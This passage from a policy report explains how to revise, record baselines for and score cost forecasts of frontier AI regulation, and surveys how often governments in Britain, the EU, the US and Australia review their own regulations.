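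A forecast for a frontier AI law should therefore cover a year or two, with anything later presented as a scenario. Its author should also publish the events that would trigger a new forecast. For the hypothetical law, these could be:

- legislators or the regulator change the threshold or the required tests;
- an official register shows fewer than 5 or more than 13 developers;
- two developers report testing costs outside the range of $0.6 million to $15 million;
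- twelve months pass without any of these events.

Writing the triggers down in advance makes it harder to ignore bad news or to revise only when the new answer is convenient.

AI could make frequent updates cheap. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But forecasting a rule's cost means estimating how much more developers will spend if the law takes effect than they would without it. This is a conditional forecast, which Alexander lists among the field's remaining challenges, so we can't yet judge how well an AI can forecast a law's cost from its good record on elections or product releases.

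### What to record before the rule starts

A later reviewer can't reconstruct what developers were spending before the law unless someone records it in time. Evaluators of the EU's noise directive, for example, had no impact assessment to start from, so they had to use noise data from the first round of mapping under the directive as their baseline. The European Court of Auditors cites this case in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) as an example of evaluators handling poor data well.

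For the hypothetical law, the forecaster should save the text of the bill, the list of eight expected developers, the source of every input and the full calculation. The regulator should ask each developer for the previous year's staff hours on testing, computing bill for tests, payments to outside testers and days between the end of training and release, then ask for the same figures each year after the law starts. Developers will change their testing for other reasons too, so the regulator should also ask which tests they would have run without the law. Their answers will be imperfect, and some developers will have an interest in the result, but a rough baseline is much better than a guess made five years later.

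Gibson and Kenche recommend that the original impact assessment include a monitoring plan that names the data, the measures of success and the outside events most likely to affect the result. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee has rated more than one in five of these plans weak or very weak.

### How to score the result

The simplest score is the outcome divided by the forecast. Suppose six of the eight developers comply and spend an extra $5 million each, for a total of $30 million. The score is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25, so the cost was 25% above the central estimate.

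The same method works for each input, and multiplying the input scores gives the score for the total. The number of paying developers scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the cost per developer scores 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67, so the total scores 0.75 × 1.67 = 1.25. The total looks fairly accurate only because two larger errors partly cancelled out, so a forecaster who checked just the total would learn very little.

Scores of 0.5 and 2 are equally large errors, one too high and one too low. Averaging the logarithms of the scores across several forecasts treats them that way, which suits forecasts of the median.

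The range needs its own check. Nine out of ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 90% ranges. With ten independent forecasts and ranges of the right width, seven or fewer outcomes will fall inside only about 7% of the time, so seven hits is a fair reason to widen the next set. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside the stated interval. If those were 90% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits about 8% of the time. All five forecasts also depended on how fast AI was improving, so they are weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

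Counting only how often outcomes fall within the forecast ranges rewards ranges that are too wide to be useful. Statisticians correct for this with an interval score, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, the score for a 90% range is ln(high ÷ low), plus a penalty of 20 times the logarithmic distance by which the outcome misses the range. If the law costs $30 million, the range of $4.5 million to $129 million scores 3.4, while a narrower range of $12 million to $48 million scores 1.4. If the law costs $60 million, the wide range still scores 3.4, but the narrower one scores 5.8.

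For incident reports, the forecaster should give a probability and score it by its squared error, because the count may be zero and a ratio wouldn't work. Lower scores are again better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of no reports scores 0.09 if there are none and 0.49 if there are some.

A single result can't prove how good a forecast was, because luck also affects accuracy. Gibson and Kenche suggest sorting the causes of each error by whether the analysts had considered them, should have considered them or couldn't reasonably have foreseen them. Errors from causes that analysts should have considered are the most useful for improving the next estimate.

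### How often governments carry out reviews

Most government departments are reluctant to check their own forecasts. In Britain, new regulations must generally include a duty to review them within five years, or ministers must explain why they don't. In 2021 departments completed only 40% of these reviews on time, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). Departments sent the committee 140 advance assessments but only 30 reviews between January 2021 and February 2025, according to its *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025).

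The committee began publishing each department's backlog in April 2025. The number of overdue reviews fell from over 80 to 47 by December but was still 47 the following May, because new reviews fell due as quickly as departments finished old ones (Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026)). By November 2026 it was 40 (Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026)). Publicity seems to have helped, though several departments have missed deadlines they set themselves. The government's own list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025* (2025), includes an overdue review of company reporting rules from 2018. That kind of review could have helped someone estimate the cost of a reporting duty for AI developers.

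The European Commission does more reviews than most governments, but they are usually late. Of 85 that the European Court of Auditors checked for timing, 69 missed their deadlines. Full evaluations were late by just over 16 months on average. The auditors also examined the data used in 80 finished reviews. In two-thirds of these, the reviewers acknowledged limitations in the data.

In the United States, every administration since Jimmy Carter's has launched a review of existing rules. Aldy (2014), in *Learning from Experience*, found that federal agencies completed more than a third of over 650 reviews planned under President Obama within two years of finalizing their plans. More than 90% of the completed reviews led to changes in the rules. But none of the recent major rules that Aldy examined included a plan for analyzing its effects later. Fraas and colleagues add that American reviews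 rarely repeat the original cost-benefit analysis. An agency can therefore review and change a rule without learning whether its forecast was right.

Gibson and Kenche blame weak incentives to review policies. Ministers and officials advance their careers by launching new policies, while reviews are never urgent and may expose mistakes by the people who ordered them. British departments also face no real penalty for missing the legal deadline for a review. The think tank American Action Forum makes the same complaint about American agencies in *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review*.

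Completed reviews may also come too late or go unread. Britain published its review of a 5p charge on plastic bags three months after deciding to double the charge. In a 2013 review, the Commission warned that vehicle emission tests might not reflect real driving. Its impact assessment on vehicle emissions two months later did not consider this warning, and the Volkswagen diesel scandal broke in 2015.

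Australia completes close to 100% of its required reviews. It requires them for fewer rules, publishes a list of missing reviews, and has the prime minister follow up with the ministers responsible. Legislators could also make a rule expire unless someone reviews it, though supporters may extend a popular rule without looking at the evidence. Aldy recommends that agencies describe the planned analysis in the rule and assign the analysis to officials who neither wrote the rule nor enforce it.

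Timing is a harder problem for AI. The Commission's guidelines call for at least three full years of data before an evaluation, and by then the models, tests and companies may all have changed. But a regulator could compare the number of developers and their testing bills with the forecasts every year, and evaluate later whether the law made anyone safer.

### What data from 2027 could test

New York, California and the EU should produce several figures in 2027 that can test the estimates from earlier sections.

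| Data | Forecast to compare | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| New York's list of large developers that have filed | 7 large developers covered (range 5 to 12); 6.5 filings | Omits companies that should have filed but didn't |
| New York's charges to developers | $286,000 each if the office costs $2 million and seven pay | The state may not publish each bill |
| California's first yearly summary of incident reports | 0.35 reports from large developers; 70% chance of none | May include reports from the public |
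| Frameworks and model reports on developers' websites | Nearly all large developers publish on time | Shows nothing about whether they ran the promised tests |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | 10 to 25 providers | The Commission may still be adding models |

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update that last list. If it includes 12 companies, the range of 10 to 25 will have been correct, and the Commission's estimate of a "handful" will look low.

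Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California can share its confidential incident reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government. A legislative committee could therefore use them to check a forecast that outside researchers can't.

Checking the 2021 cost forecasts for the EU's high-risk systems will have to wait until after 2027, because there will be less than a month of data from that year.

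The biggest gap is the cost per developer. None of the sources in the table gives the hours, computing bills or testers' fees that compliance requires. Unless a regulator asks for these figures or developers volunteer them, the count of developers will improve in 2027 but the total cost will remain almost as uncertain as before. The figures would also be useful in other states, since CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with similar core duties.

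### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Which version of the rule does the forecast cover, and for which years?
2. Is the cost the full amount, or only what the rule adds to existing work?
3. Can you rebuild the total from the number covered, the share that comply and the cost for each?
4. Which input has the widest range, and who supplied its highest and lowest values?
5. Is the central figure a median, an average or an upper bound?
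6. How often does the forecaster expect the outcome to fall inside the range?
7. Which costs are missing, such as delays, abandoned products or repairs before a first audit?
8. What events would make the forecaster revise the estimate?
9. Which figure, published by what date, could show that the forecast was wrong?
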